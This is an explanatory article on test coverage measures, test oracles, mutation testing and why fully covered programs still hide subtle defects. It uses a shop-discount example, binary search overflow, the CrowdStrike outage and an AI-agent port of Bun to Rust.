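# Test coverage, subtle defects, and whether AI coding agents will spot small defects better than people

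## What coverage measures and what counts as a small defect

Test coverage, or code coverage, measures how much of a program its tests run. A coverage tool records which parts of the code ran during the tests and gives their share as a percentage. Large companies compute coverage routinely. *Code coverage at Google* (Ivankovic, Just and Fraser, 2019) reports that Google does so for one billion lines of code a day, in seven programming languages.

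Programs with full test coverage still ship with defects (bugs), which are mistakes in the code that make the program do something wrong under some condition. So what can we infer about a program's correctness from its coverage figure? AI coding agents are language models that can read files, run commands and tests, and act on the results over many steps. Will they find small defects better than people do?

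*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Agents built on Anthropic's model Claude, about 64 of them at the peak, ported 535,496 lines in 11 days. One agent wrote each piece of code, and at least two others, whose only job was to find bugs, reviewed it. Sumner merged the result once the entire existing test suite passed on all six platforms. On one platform, the suite ran 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million individual checks. The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which are things that worked before and then stopped working. One printed a stray "r" at the end of package names. Another crashed Bun on some real projects, partly because the new code used a placeholder value of 64 where the original had 2,048.

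Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so this is an insider's account. It gives only the number of known misses, 19. To grade the reviewing agents, we would also need to know how many defects they caught and how many human reviewers would have caught in the same code, but the port had no human control group.

### A test is an input and an oracle

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) divides a test into an input, the program, the output, and the oracle, which decides whether the output is right. An oracle may be an assertion (a line in the test that fails unless some condition holds), a written specification, or a second program that should give the same answer. The input is usually easy to supply, but for most real programs nobody has a list of right answers. Testers call this the oracle problem.

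Take a shop that gives members 60% off and gives 50% off for a coupon. Its price function looks like this:

```
function price(base, member, coupon):
    discount = 0
    if member:
        discount = discount + 60
    if coupon:
        discount = discount + 50
    return base * (100 - discount) / 100
```

A test for a member without a coupon passes in a base price of 100 and checks that the result is 40. The oracle, 40, comes from the shop's rule, outside the code.

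Coverage doesn't measure how good that comparison is. If the test checked only that the function returned some number, the same lines would run and coverage would be the same, but every test would pass even if a programmer typed 6 instead of 60. Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues (2021) give a realistic example of a function that copies text into a buffer, with a test that checks only that the buffer exists. The test runs every line, but it would still pass if the line that copies the text were deleted.

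An oracle can also come from the code it is supposed to check. Suppose a developer runs the price function for a customer who has both discounts, gets −10, and pastes −10 into a test as the expected value. The test passes, and it will fail when somebody fixes the function. Mughal and Bilal call this kind of oracle implementation-derived. It catches later changes to the code but misses a bug that is already there.

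*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) defines an oracle narrowly, as the expected result of a given test on a given version of the program, and notes that one engineer's oracle may differ from another's. In the shop example, one engineer might apply the discounts one after the other and expect the customer to pay 20, while another might allow only the larger discount and expect 40. Both could agree without a specification that −10 is wrong, because the price of a purchase should not be negative.

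This matters for AI reviewers because the AI-supplied oracle used no specification in just over half of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed. With only general knowledge, an AI can tell that −10 is wrong but not whether the right answer is 20 or 40.

### Statements, branches, conditions and paths

Statement coverage is the share of statements that the tests ran. The price function has six statements, counting the two "if" lines, and one test of a customer with both discounts runs them all. Branch coverage, which aviation documents call decision coverage, is the share of branch outcomes that the tests produced. Each "if" can be true or false, so the function has four outcomes, and the same test produces two of them.

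Tools that count whole lines are even more lenient. The developers of SQLite, a widely used database library, point out that a one-line "if this, do that" counts as tested even when the condition is never true. When each "if" in the price function is on the same line as its action, testing only a customer with no discount gives 100% coverage.

Most programmers would first write two tests, one for a member without a coupon and one for a coupon holder who is not a member. The function correctly returns 40 and 50. Together the tests run all six statements and cover all four branch outcomes, so statement and branch coverage are both 100%. But for a member with a coupon, the discounts add up to 110%, and the function turns a price of 100 into −10.

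| Customers tested | Statements | Branch outcomes | Paths | Does −10 appear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither discount | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | no |
| both discounts | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | yes |
| member only; coupon only | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | no |
| neither discount; both discounts | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | yes |
| all four kinds of customer | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | yes |

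The two pairs of tests in the middle of the table have the same figures in every column, but only one pair reveals the defect. The single test of a customer with both discounts also reveals it, with half the branch coverage of the member-only and coupon-only pair.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is a stricter measure for decisions that combine several conditions. The tests must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself. Suppose the shop extends the member discount to staff, so that the first line becomes "if member or staff". Two tests, one with a member who is not staff and one with a customer who is neither, produce both outcomes of that decision. They would also pass if the programmer had forgotten to type "or staff". *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) works through this form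 of decision and shows that MC/DC requires a third test, in which only the second condition is true. A decision with n inputs generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. For ten inputs, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

That economy explains MC/DC's appeal, but MC/DC covers conditions only within each decision. In the shop's original function, each "if" has only one condition, so MC/DC requires nothing beyond branch coverage, and the member-only and coupon-only tests satisfy it. The defect occurs when two separate decisions are both true.

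Path coverage is the share of whole routes through the code that the tests ran. The price function has four routes, one for each kind of customer, so full path coverage would have required a test of all four. Each further independent "if" doubles the number of routes, so a function with 20 of them has 1,048,576 routes. Two tests are still enough for full branch coverage of that function, provided the second customer differs from the first on every condition.

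A computer can run a million short tests quickly, but supplying a million right answers is harder. At 40 "ifs" the number of routes passes a trillion, and even running the tests becomes a problem. NASA, the US space agency, therefore uses a much smaller number, cyclomatic complexity, and tells developers to re-examine any safety-critical component that scores above 15. The metric counts what the agency calls independent paths, which for simple code is the number of "ifs" plus one. The price function scores 3. A function with 20 "ifs" scores 21, although it has a million routes.

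### Coverage as a target

Many organisations require teams to reach a set coverage percentage. Arguelles, Ivanković and Bender (2020), writing on Google's testing blog, say the company's general guideline is that 60% is acceptable, 75% commendable and 90% exemplary. For a single code change, they consider 99% a reasonable goal and 90% a good lower limit. They recommend that teams block releases that fall below the team's standard, but warn that engineers may treat the number as a box to tick.

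According to Arguelles and colleagues, low coverage guarantees that large areas of the product go untested, but high coverage guarantees only that the tests ran the code. They describe two ways that missing tests let bad code through. Either the tests never reached some piece of code, which a coverage report exposes easily, or they reached it but left out an edge case, which the report can hardly expose. The member with a coupon in the price function is an example of the second. Arguelles and colleagues call it an open research question whether coverage alone reduces defects, and experiments on test suites have mostly found coverage a weak predictor of how many defects a suite detects. One reason is that the established measures treat every statement or branch as equally important, as Ivanković, Petrović and colleagues (2024) point out in *Productive Coverage*.

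Safety standards go further than Google does. Aviation authorities use DO-178C to judge airborne software. Under the FAA's circular *AC 20-115D* (2017), developers should satisfy every objective that DO-178C sets for their software's level. Level A is the most critical. According to Hayhurst and colleagues, the previous edition, DO-178B, required statement coverage for levels A to C, branch coverage for A and B, and MC/DC for A alone. DO-178C keeps the MC/DC requirement for level A.

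Aviation developers must also write their tests from the requirements and only then measure coverage, to check whether the tests left any code unexercised. This is a better use of coverage than treating it only as a target. It would not have caught the shop's defect, though, if the shop's requirements were "members get 60% off" and "a coupon gives 50% off". Writing one test for each requirement would produce the two tests that miss the defect, and the coverage check would find no unexercised code.

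NASA's *SWE-219* requires 100% MC/DC for all safety-critical software on the grounds that this "ensures thorough testing of all execution paths". That is wrong, because tests can reach 100% MC/DC on a seven-line price function while running only half its paths. *SWE-219* also argues, more plausibly, that MC/DC is a compromise between branch coverage and testing every combination of conditions, and needs far fewer tests than the latter. It still takes a lot of work, and SQLite's developers, who maintain 100% MC/DC for the core of their library, say the effort is probably not cost-effective for a typical application.

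### Size, rarity and severity

People use "small defect" in several senses without distinguishing them. From here on, a small or subtle defect is a mistake of a few lines or fewer, or one that shows only under rare inputs, states or timings. Its effect may still be enormous. An escaped defect is one that passed testing and review and reached released code.

Size is the hardest of these to define, because sometimes no line is wrong. Each line of the price function does what its author meant, but the function lacks a line that caps the discount or picks the larger one, so the size of the mistake is the size of the repair.

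A failure at the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike shows that the three properties are distinct. The company's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a miscount. In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new kind of detection template to its Windows software. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the code supplied only 20. The tests and the first several updates sent to customers used a wildcard in field 21, which matches anything, so the software never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July 2024 an update required a specific value in that field, and the software read past the end of its list and crashed the machine.

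The mistake was one item in a list. It caused no failures for about five months, through an automated test set of 12 fixed cases, a stress test and real use. Then a new file made failure almost certain on any Windows machine that received it, though nobody had changed the faulty code. How often a defect causes failures therefore depends on the inputs as well as the code, and it can change suddenly. Communications of the ACM reports that the crash brought down millions of Windows computers, that hospitals cancelled surgeries and airlines grounded planes, and that emergency call centres had outages lasting several hours.

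Most rare defects never cause a failure like the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. The software researcher Hatton recounts a well-known study at IBM in which Ed Adams found that about 2% of faults caused most of the observed failures, while a third of all faults caused failures so rarely that for practical purposes they never did. The number of defects found is therefore a poor basis for comparing reviewers. A reviewer who reports forty faults from that third has found forty real defects but may have helped no users. A reviewer who reported only the missing 21st input behind the CrowdStrike outage would have done more good, but a count of defects would rank that reviewer lower.

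### Review, recall and precision

Code review, in which a person or an AI system reads a proposed change before a project accepts it, can catch defects that coverage cannot. A reviewer who sees discounts of 60 and 50 a few lines apart may add them up without running anything. The reviewer is much less likely to do so if the discounts are in different files, written a year apart.

Recall is the share of existing defects that a reviewer or tool finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are real defects rather than false alarms. If a change contains ten defects and a reviewer files eight reports, six of them real, recall is 60% and precision is 75%. Both measures are needed because either one alone is easy to inflate. A tool that flagged every line would have perfect recall but be useless, and one that reported a single obvious error a month could have perfect precision.

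Precision can be measured by checking whether each reported defect is real, but measuring recall also requires the total number of defects in the code, which nobody knows for real software. Researchers work around this by planting defects or by using old code whose defects have since been found, though in the second case the total includes only the defects that someone eventually noticed.

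## Theory: why a fully covered program can still be wrong

A test exposes a defect only if four things happen in order. The test must run the faulty code. That code must put the program into a wrong state, for example by storing a wrong value in a variable. The wrong state must carry through to the output, and an oracle must detect that the output is wrong. Testers call this the RIPR model, for reachability, infection, propagation and revealability. *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis* (2019) credits Voas with the original analysis of the first three steps, and Li and Offutt with adding the fourth.

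Coverage records only the first step. Hossain and Dwyer (2022) point out in *Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* that a test suite with no oracles can reach 100% coverage.

### From a wrong line to a wrong answer

*Formal Analysis of Reachability, Infection and Propagation Conditions in Mutation Testing* (2024) works out the first three steps for a tiny function that should return the smaller of two numbers. With the defect planted, the function looks like this:

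```
function min(a, b):
    smallest = b        # should be: smallest = a
    if b < a:
        smallest = b
    return smallest
```

Every test runs the faulty line, which stores a wrong value whenever a and b differ. But if b is smaller, the correct answer is b, so the function still returns the right result. The output is wrong only when b is larger than a.

| a, b | Runs the faulty line | Stores a wrong value | Returns a wrong answer |
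|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | yes | no | no |
| 5, 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 3, 5 | yes | yes | yes |

The first two tests together run every statement, produce both outcomes of the "if" and take both routes through the function, so a tester can reach 100% path coverage and see nothing wrong. In the shop example, full path coverage would have revealed the −10. Even the third test exposes the defect only if its oracle compares the result with 3.

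Some measures close part of this gap. Checked coverage counts a statement only if it ran and influenced a value that an oracle checks. Hossain and Dwyer note that this still doesn't guarantee detection, since the oracle may be too weak to tell a right value from a wrong one. Mutation testing goes further by planting small artificial defects, called mutants, and counting how many the tests detect, so a test gets credit only when all four steps happen. If a tool planted the defect above in a correct version of the function, the tests (4, 4) and (5, 3) would both pass, and the developer would learn that a case was missing. But the tool may have to rerun the whole test suite for every mutant, and it measures only whether the tests detect the kinds of defects it plants.

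Tests in real projects often run a defect without exposing it. In *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018) studied 395 real defects in six Java libraries. For each defect, students wrote a checker that reported whether a test had run the faulty code and whether the program's state had gone wrong, and two of the researchers validated every checker. About 120,000 test runs entered a method containing a defect. In 47% of them, the test ran the faulty code but the state stayed correct. In another 30%, the state went wrong but the test still passed. Only 930 runs failed, about 1% of those that ran the faulty code.

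Most of these runs came from one library, Closure, whose tests exercise unusually large parts of the program at once. Without Closure, about 6% of the runs that reached a defect failed. Both figures come from defects that somebody eventually found and fixed, so they exclude any that no test or user ever triggered.

Wrong values get lost because many operations throw information away. A line that keeps only the remainder after division by 3 turns both 1 and 4 into 1, so if a defect produces 4 instead of 1, the error disappears at that line. Comparisons also lose information, since many different numbers are greater than zero. Abou Assi and colleagues found that runs that corrupted the program's state but still passed went through more code after the defect, and more of these operations, than failing runs did. Tests that exercised many methods at once were also more likely to miss wrong states.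 In the nine faulty versions of two smaller programs that they examined more closely, the error always vanished after the faulty function had returned, so a test that checked that function directly would have had a better chance of catching it.

### The midpoint of a binary search

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array. It looks at the middle element, discards the half that cannot contain the value, and repeats. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, describes a defect in the version that he wrote for Java's standard library, in the line that finds the middle:

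```
mid = (low + high) / 2
```

Here low and high are the first and last positions still being searched. A test that searches a three-element array runs this line. Since the line contains no condition, branch coverage and MC/DC require no further tests of it.

Java stores these positions as 32-bit integers, whose maximum value is 2,147,483,647, or 2³¹ − 1. If low + high goes above that, the sum wraps round to a negative number. Half of it is still negative, and the program crashes when it tries to read an element at that position. In C, the result is unpredictable.

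Bloch says the bug can appear in arrays of about a billion elements, 2³⁰ or more. At exactly 2³⁰ elements the search still works, because the last position is 2³⁰ − 1 and twice that just fits. With one more element, a search that ends at the last position crashes. It takes the same route through the loop as a search that succeeded in the shorter array, so tests can cover every route and still miss the failure. In an array of two billion elements, any search for a value in the upper half crashes at its second step.

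Every test reaches this defect, but no test on an array of ordinary size produces a wrong state, which is the second of the four steps. Once the state is wrong, the crash makes the last two steps easy. Mutation testing wouldn't have helped much, because a typical mutant would change the plus sign to a minus, and a test on ten elements would detect that.

Jon Bentley, whose book *Programming Pearls* taught the algorithm to a generation of programmers, had both tested his version and proved it correct. He argued that the line sets the midpoint to the average of the two positions, rounded down, which is true of whole numbers in mathematics but not always of 32-bit integers. The defect went unnoticed in the book for about two decades and in Java's library for about nine years, until it broke somebody's program. Bloch writes that arrays of a billion elements were inconceivable in the 1980s but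 common at Google by 2006. As in the CrowdStrike outage, the faulty code stayed the same while its inputs changed.

One repair is to write low + (high − low) / 2, which never exceeds high. Any set of tests gives the faulty line and the repaired one the same coverage. To see the crash in Java's original function, a tester would need an array larger than four gigabytes and a reason to try one that large. A reviewer who knows that 32-bit sums can overflow needs only to read the line, so reading the code may find this defect with much less effort than running it.

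### Code that nobody wrote

Coverage measures how much of the existing code the tests run, so it cannot reveal a check that the programmer left out. *Structural Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, calls such omissions missing path faults. Its example is a function that decodes the text in web requests, turning %3D into an equals sign, for instance. Suppose the specification requires the function to skip control characters, such as "delete", which have no visible symbol, but the function decodes them like any others. Its tests can run every line and branch without including a control character, because no part of the code treats them differently.

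The shop's missing cap on discounts is a defect of this type, as was the missing check on the list's length in CrowdStrike's software. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) calls missing logic the most common programmer mistake and recommends tests based on the specification, which are especially good at finding it. For example, a tester who reads in the specification that control characters must be skipped will test the program with one.

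That works only if the rules cover the case that the code omits. If the rules omit it too, as the shop's did, finding the defect requires asking which cases the rules leave out.

### The oracle problem

The last of the four steps depends on the quality of the oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) compares real oracles with an imaginary one that always gives the right verdict. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. In general, no real oracle is both sound and complete.

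When a shop member uses a coupon, an oracle that fails only on crashes is complete because it never rejects a right answer, but it is not sound because it accepts −10. The rule that a price must never be negative rejects −10 but would accept 3, which is also wrong. The test where a developer pasted in −10 as the expected value is neither sound nor complete, because it accepts that wrong answer and rejects every right one.

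Barr and colleagues found that researchers had paid much less attention to checking outputs than to generating inputs automatically. They collected 694 publications on oracles from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with oracles based on a formal specification, and 245 with oracles derived from other material, such as an earlier version of the program, its documentation or a known relation between outputs. Another 76 dealt with implicit oracles, which detect behavior that is wrong in almost any program, such as a crash. The remaining 56 dealt with how to cope without an automatic oracle.

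Oracles derived from relations are attractive because nobody has to know the right answer. For example, doubling the shop's base price should double what the customer pays. But the faulty function satisfies this rule, turning 100 into −10 and 200 into −20. An implicit oracle would have caught the midpoint defect, given a large enough array, but would never catch the shop's. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes or failed checks, is therefore much better suited to some defects than to others.

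Barr and colleagues write that when no automatic oracle is adequate, the final source of oracle information is a person, who may know informal expectations that nobody wrote down. People are fallible too. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* treats all oracles as heuristics, which are useful for making decisions but sometimes point to the wrong one.

### How many runs a rare failure needs

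Suppose a defect makes a program fail on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use. If testers draw inputs independently at random from the same distribution and recognize every failure, each test passes with probability 1 − p, and the defect survives N tests with probability (1 − p)ᴺ.

| Failure rate | 1,000 runs | 100,000 runs | 1 million runs | 3 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
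| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 37% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 1 in 1 billion | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Each figure is the chance that testing misses the defect. If the defect makes one run in a million fail, 100,000 runs miss it about 90% of the time, and a million runs miss it more than a third of the time.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate of a program that has passed every test run. Setting (1 − p)ᴺ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/N. After N passing runs, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/N, because a program with a higher rate would fail at least once in N runs at least 95% of the time. So after 100,000 passing runs, the failure rate could still be about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a service that handles ten million requests a day would fail about 300 times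 a day.

The bound holds only if testers draw inputs independently from the mix that users will produce. Running a test a million times on the same input usually adds no information after the first run. The 60,624 tests that the Rust port of Bun passed were not a random sample of what users do with Bun, so the formula gives no bound for the port. The binary search would pass on a million random arrays of up to a million elements, and its true failure rate for arrays of that size is zero. The bound would be correct for those arrays but would not apply to a user whose array has two billion elements.

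Hamlet and Taylor separate two aims that testers often mix up, finding failures and gaining confidence. Tests meant to find failures should use unusual inputs, while tests meant to give confidence should resemble daily use, and so seldom fail. They conclude that passing a few cleverly chosen tests gives little reason for confidence. Four tests are enough for full path coverage of the shop's price function. If those tests had used four random customers instead, and all had passed, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 53%.

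Testing the most critical systems long enough to measure their reliability is infeasible. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, during a ten-hour mission. That is about one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy of the system, the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once reduces the wait to 114 years, but a statistically satisfactory answer would require more than one failure.

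Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also tried shortcuts. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the drop in the failure rate as developers fix bugs. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on under 0.08% after the sixth. For a system that handles ten inputs a second, the trend would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but the expected wait for the 23rd bug to appear was about 340,000 years. Faster testing helps only when the system handles few inputs, so it doesn't help with flight controls.

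The remaining shortcut is to have several teams write the program separately and use the majority output. This multiplies reliability only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot establish independence at such low failure rates. AI now makes it cheap and easy to produce a second version of a program to serve as its oracle, but the same doubt applies. If one model writes both versions, they may well share mistakes.

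Most software has much looser reliability requirements than aircraft software. A few million generated inputs take little compute and will almost certainly expose a defect that causes a failure once in 100,000 runs, provided that the inputs resemble real use and the oracle is good. Random testing is unlikely to find a defect that causes a failure less than about once in a billion runs, and whoever finds it will probably do so by reasoning about the code.

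### What a conclusive set of tests would require

In 1972 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra claimed that testing can "show the presence of bugs, but never their absence". *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) quotes his remark and treats it as a challenge that later research took up. A quiz about binary search in Communications of the ACM illustrates the difference between showing that a program is wrong and showing that it is right. Readers needed only one failing input to show that each of the first versions was wrong, but for version six the question was whether they could find an argument that it was right.

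Taken literally, the dictum has exceptions, because testing every possible input does prove a program correct. At a billion tests a second, this takes about four seconds for a function of one 32-bit integer, 585 years for a function of two, such as the minimum function above, and about 2.5 trillion years for a function of three.

Could a well-chosen sample do the work of the whole? In 1975 Goodenough and Gerhart gave a surprising answer in *Toward a theory of test data selection*. They proved that properly structured tests can show that a program contains no errors, provided that the rule for choosing the tests, called the criterion, meets two conditions:

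- Reliability: all sets of tests that satisfy the criterion agree. Either every such set passes or every such set fails.
- Validity: if the program is wrong, at least one set of tests that satisfies the criterion fails.

To prove this, suppose that one set of tests satisfying the criterion passes. By reliability, every other such set passes too. But if the program were wrong, then by validity at least one such set would fail. The program is therefore correct.

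Branch coverage of the shop's price function is valid because testing a customer with neither discount and a customer with both satisfies it and reveals the −10. It is not reliable because the member-only and coupon-only tests also satisfy it and pass. The rule "test one member without a coupon, at a price of 100" is reliable because it allows only one set of tests, but it is not valid because that set misses the defect. For any given program, every criterion is valid, reliable or both. If a criterion is not valid, the program is wrong but every test set that satisfies the criterion passes, so the criterion is reliable.

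Meeting both conditions at once is hard without already knowing where the defects are. Zhu and colleagues report that Howden showed in 1976 that no computable criterion can do it for programs in general. Such a criterion would provide a procedure for deciding whether any program is correct, which computability theory rules out.

Hamlet and Taylor consider sorting all inputs into groups so that, within each group, the specification demands one output and the program gives one output. A single test from each group would then be conclusive. In their example, a program that should classify triangles prints "equilateral" for some that are only isosceles. Those triangles form their own group, but a tester who doesn't know about the defect doesn't know that the group exists. Testing ordinary equilateral triangles would not reveal the defect. To be sure that no such group exists, the tester would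 have to prove the program correct, which would make the tests unnecessary. Formal verification uses such a proof, checked by a computer.

### Why a stricter criterion may find less

After Howden's result, research moved from ideal criteria to practical ones, and many studies compared how strict the criteria were. One criterion subsumes another if every set of tests that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, branch coverage subsumes statement coverage. Frankl and Weyuker (1993) proved in *A formal analysis of the fault-detecting ability of testing methods* that the stricter criterion can still find fewer defects.

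For example, suppose a tester writes as few tests as possible for the price function. Full statement coverage takes one test, which must be the customer with both discounts because no other customer runs both discount lines. That test returns −10, so it always finds the defect. Full branch coverage takes two tests. Either of the pairs compared earlier achieves it, but only the pair in which one customer has neither discount and the other has both finds the defect. A tester who picks one of the pairs at random therefore finds the defect half the time, despite using twice as many tests and a stricter criterion.

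Zhu later found that a stricter criterion is at least as good as a weaker one if testers choose their tests without regard to the criterion and use it only to decide when to stop. This is because they can never stop earlier under the stricter one. Suppose the shop's four kinds of customer are equally common and the testers draw customers at random until they reach full coverage. They will find the defect two times in three under either criterion, though branch coverage takes more draws on average.

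This supports the aviation practice of writing tests from the requirements and measuring coverage afterwards. An AI agent told to raise a project's coverage to 90% is in a worse position, because it chooses tests to reach that number. The easiest test that runs a line will often be one like (4, 4) for the minimum function, which runs the faulty line but cannot expose the fault.

Many random tests can also outperform fewer carefully selected ones. Duran and Ntafos simulated a tester who divides the inputs into groups and tests one from each, and found that 100 random tests detected more errors than 50 tests chosen this way. Hamlet and Taylor thought this counterintuitive, ran a more extensive simulation and largely confirmed it. Zhu and colleagues fairly object that the simulated failure rates were rather arbitrary. The comparison also assumes that 100 random tests take less effort than 50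 selected ones, which depends on having an oracle that can judge 100 outputs with little effort.

### What an unexecuted line proves

All four steps are necessary, so tests that never run a line cannot reveal a defect in it, even one that would often cause failures in use. Low coverage is therefore stronger evidence of poor testing than high coverage is of good testing, as Arguelles and colleagues at Google noted.

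Like the aviation rules, *Structural Testing* recommends choosing tests mainly from the specification and then asking why some code never ran. The tests may have left out a case, or the code may handle a situation missing from the specification. Sometimes no input can reach the code.

The textbook's example is a hash table, which stores each entry at a position computed from its name. Two names sometimes lead to the same position, and the program needs separate code for these collisions. A good specification requires only that the table store and return entries, so a tester working from it has no reason to cause a collision. If none happens by chance, the collision code stays untested, and even the simplest coverage report will show that gap.

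## Experiments on test suites: how well coverage predicts defects found

To find out whether suites with higher coverage detect more defects, researchers need a program with many known defects and many test suites to run against it. Real defects are slow to collect and confirm, so most of these experiments use mutants instead. Their results apply to real defects only to the extent that mutants resemble them.

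### How mutation testing works

A mutation tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change. It draws the changes from a short list of rules, called mutation operators, which replace a constant, swap one arithmetic or comparison operator for another, alter a branch condition, or delete a statement. The tool then runs the test suite on every mutant. The suite kills a mutant if any test fails; otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the suite kills.

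Some changes don't affect what a program does. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, give the example of a loop that counts up from zero and stops at 10, which behaves the same whether the condition is "equals 10" or "is at least 10". No test can kill such an equivalent mutant, so it shouldn't count against the suite. However, no procedure can recognise every equivalent mutant.

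Two tests give the shop's price function full branch coverage. One checks that a member without a coupon pays 40, and the other that a coupon holder who is not a member pays 50.

| Change to the function | Member only | Coupon only | Both discounts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | 50 | −10 | both tests pass |
| member line adds 0 instead of 60 | 100 | 50 | 50 | killed |
| coupon line sets the discount to 50 instead of adding 50 | 40 | 50 | 50 | survives |
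| member line sets the discount to 60 instead of adding 60 | 40 | 50 | −10 | equivalent |

The surviving mutant is useful because killing it requires a test of a customer with both discounts, and working out what that customer should pay ought to reveal that −10 is wrong. But a developer who runs the function and pastes −10 into the test as the expected result also kills the mutant, which raises the mutation score without fixing the defect.

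### Do mutants stand in for real defects?

Andrews et al. (2005) compared mutants with real defects and with defects planted by hand. They concluded that mutants resemble real defects, while the hand-planted defects seemed harder to detect. However, only one of their eight programs, with 5,905 lines of C, contained real defects. A later replication on that program found only a weak correlation between mutation score and the detection of real defects.

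Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) worked on a much larger scale in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They collected 357 real defects that developers had fixed in five Java programs, and generated about 230,000 mutants. For these defects they built 480 pairs of test suites, each pair differing only by a test that exposed the defect. If mutants are good stand-ins for real defects, adding that test should also kill at least one more mutant.

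Adding the test that exposed a real defect raised the mutation score in 362 of the 480 pairs of test suites, but raised statement coverage in only 222. In the other 258, the test ran no statement that the suite had not already run, so a developer who wrote tests only to raise statement coverage would have had no reason to write it. In 153 of those 258 pairs, the test killed at least one mutant that had survived the original suite, so a developer trying to kill surviving mutants would have had a reason to write it. These tests killed only two extra mutants on average, though, compared with 28 for the tests that also raised coverage.

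The mutants that gave this signal were mostly wrong comparisons, wrong logical conditions and deleted statements. So the real defects that tests miss in covered code often behave like an off-by-one boundary, a condition that is slightly too broad, or a missing side effect.

For 95 of the 357 defects, the exposing tests killed no additional mutants. Just and colleagues read all 95 and thought that better mutation operators could imitate 32 of them, such as a call with two arguments in the wrong order, or a search for the first dot in a name where the programmer needed the last. The other 63 had no obvious operator. In 37 of these the algorithm itself was wrong, and in seven the fix was to delete code. Four involved numerical errors much like Bloch's midpoint. In one of the four, a function checked whether either of two numbers was zero by multiplying them and comparing the product with zero,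 but in 32-bit arithmetic 65,536 times 65,536 wraps round to zero.

Just and colleagues also ran 35,141 automatically generated suites. Mutation score tracked the detection of real defects better than statement coverage did in four of the five programs. They paired suites that found a defect with suites that missed it, and counted only the mutants in code that both covered. For 182 of 194 defects, the suites that found the defect still had significantly higher mutation scores.

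Papadakis and colleagues challenged this in 2018. They drew random suites of fixed sizes for 231 of the same defects and found that, among suites of the same size, the correlation between mutation score and detection was negligible to weak. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, attribute much of that weakness to how the correlation is calculated. Each suite either finds a given defect or doesn't, and if nearly every suite finds it, there is almost no variation for mutation score to predict.

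For example, 23 of the 6,068 available tests expose one of the defects in the JavaScript compiler Closure. A random tenth of the tests omits any one of the 23 with probability 90%, and omits all of them with probability 0.9²³, or about 9%, so 91% of the suites find the defect. Because so few suites miss it, Chen and colleagues calculate that even a perfect relationship between coverage and detection could produce a correlation of only about 0.56. Another defect, which only one test in the pool exposed, gave correlations of 0.57 to 0.70 among suites of equal size. This is a single example, but about 30% of the 231 defects had only one exposing test, and those are the most like the subtle defects that escape.

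A test suite that kills more mutants probably finds more real defects, but even a perfect mutation score would leave out whole classes of mistakes, the largest being wrong algorithms.

### The dispute over suite size

Inozemtseva and Holmes reviewed twelve earlier experiments on coverage. Eight found that at least one kind of coverage predicted defect detection independently of the number of tests, though often not strongly, and some saw the effect only at very high coverage. Most used tiny programs.

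Their own experiment used five open-source Java systems, the largest with 724,000 lines. They drew random suites from each project's own tests: 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30, and so on, up to suites of 3,000 where the project had enough tests. For each of the 31,000 suites, they measured coverage and counted the mutants killed. They then computed Kendall's τ, which compares suites two at a time. It is 1 if the suite with higher coverage always kills more mutants, and 0 if coverage doesn't help predict which suite kills more.

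With suites of all sizes mixed together, τ was between 0.79 and 0.95. A suite of 1,000 tests runs more code and kills more mutants than a suite of ten, so size alone could produce that correlation. Among suites of the same size, the correlation always fell, typically to a low or moderate level. In Joda Time, a date library, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. In Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, so coverage was still informative there.

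Inozemtseva and Holmes couldn't inspect some 148,000 mutants by hand to see which were equivalent, so, like many researchers, they assumed that any mutant the project's complete suite missed was equivalent. That removed 35% of the mutants in Apache POI. This matters a great deal for subtle defects, because it also removed every planted defect that would have escaped the project's real tests. The experiment therefore measures how well coverage predicts the detection of defects that the full suite could catch.

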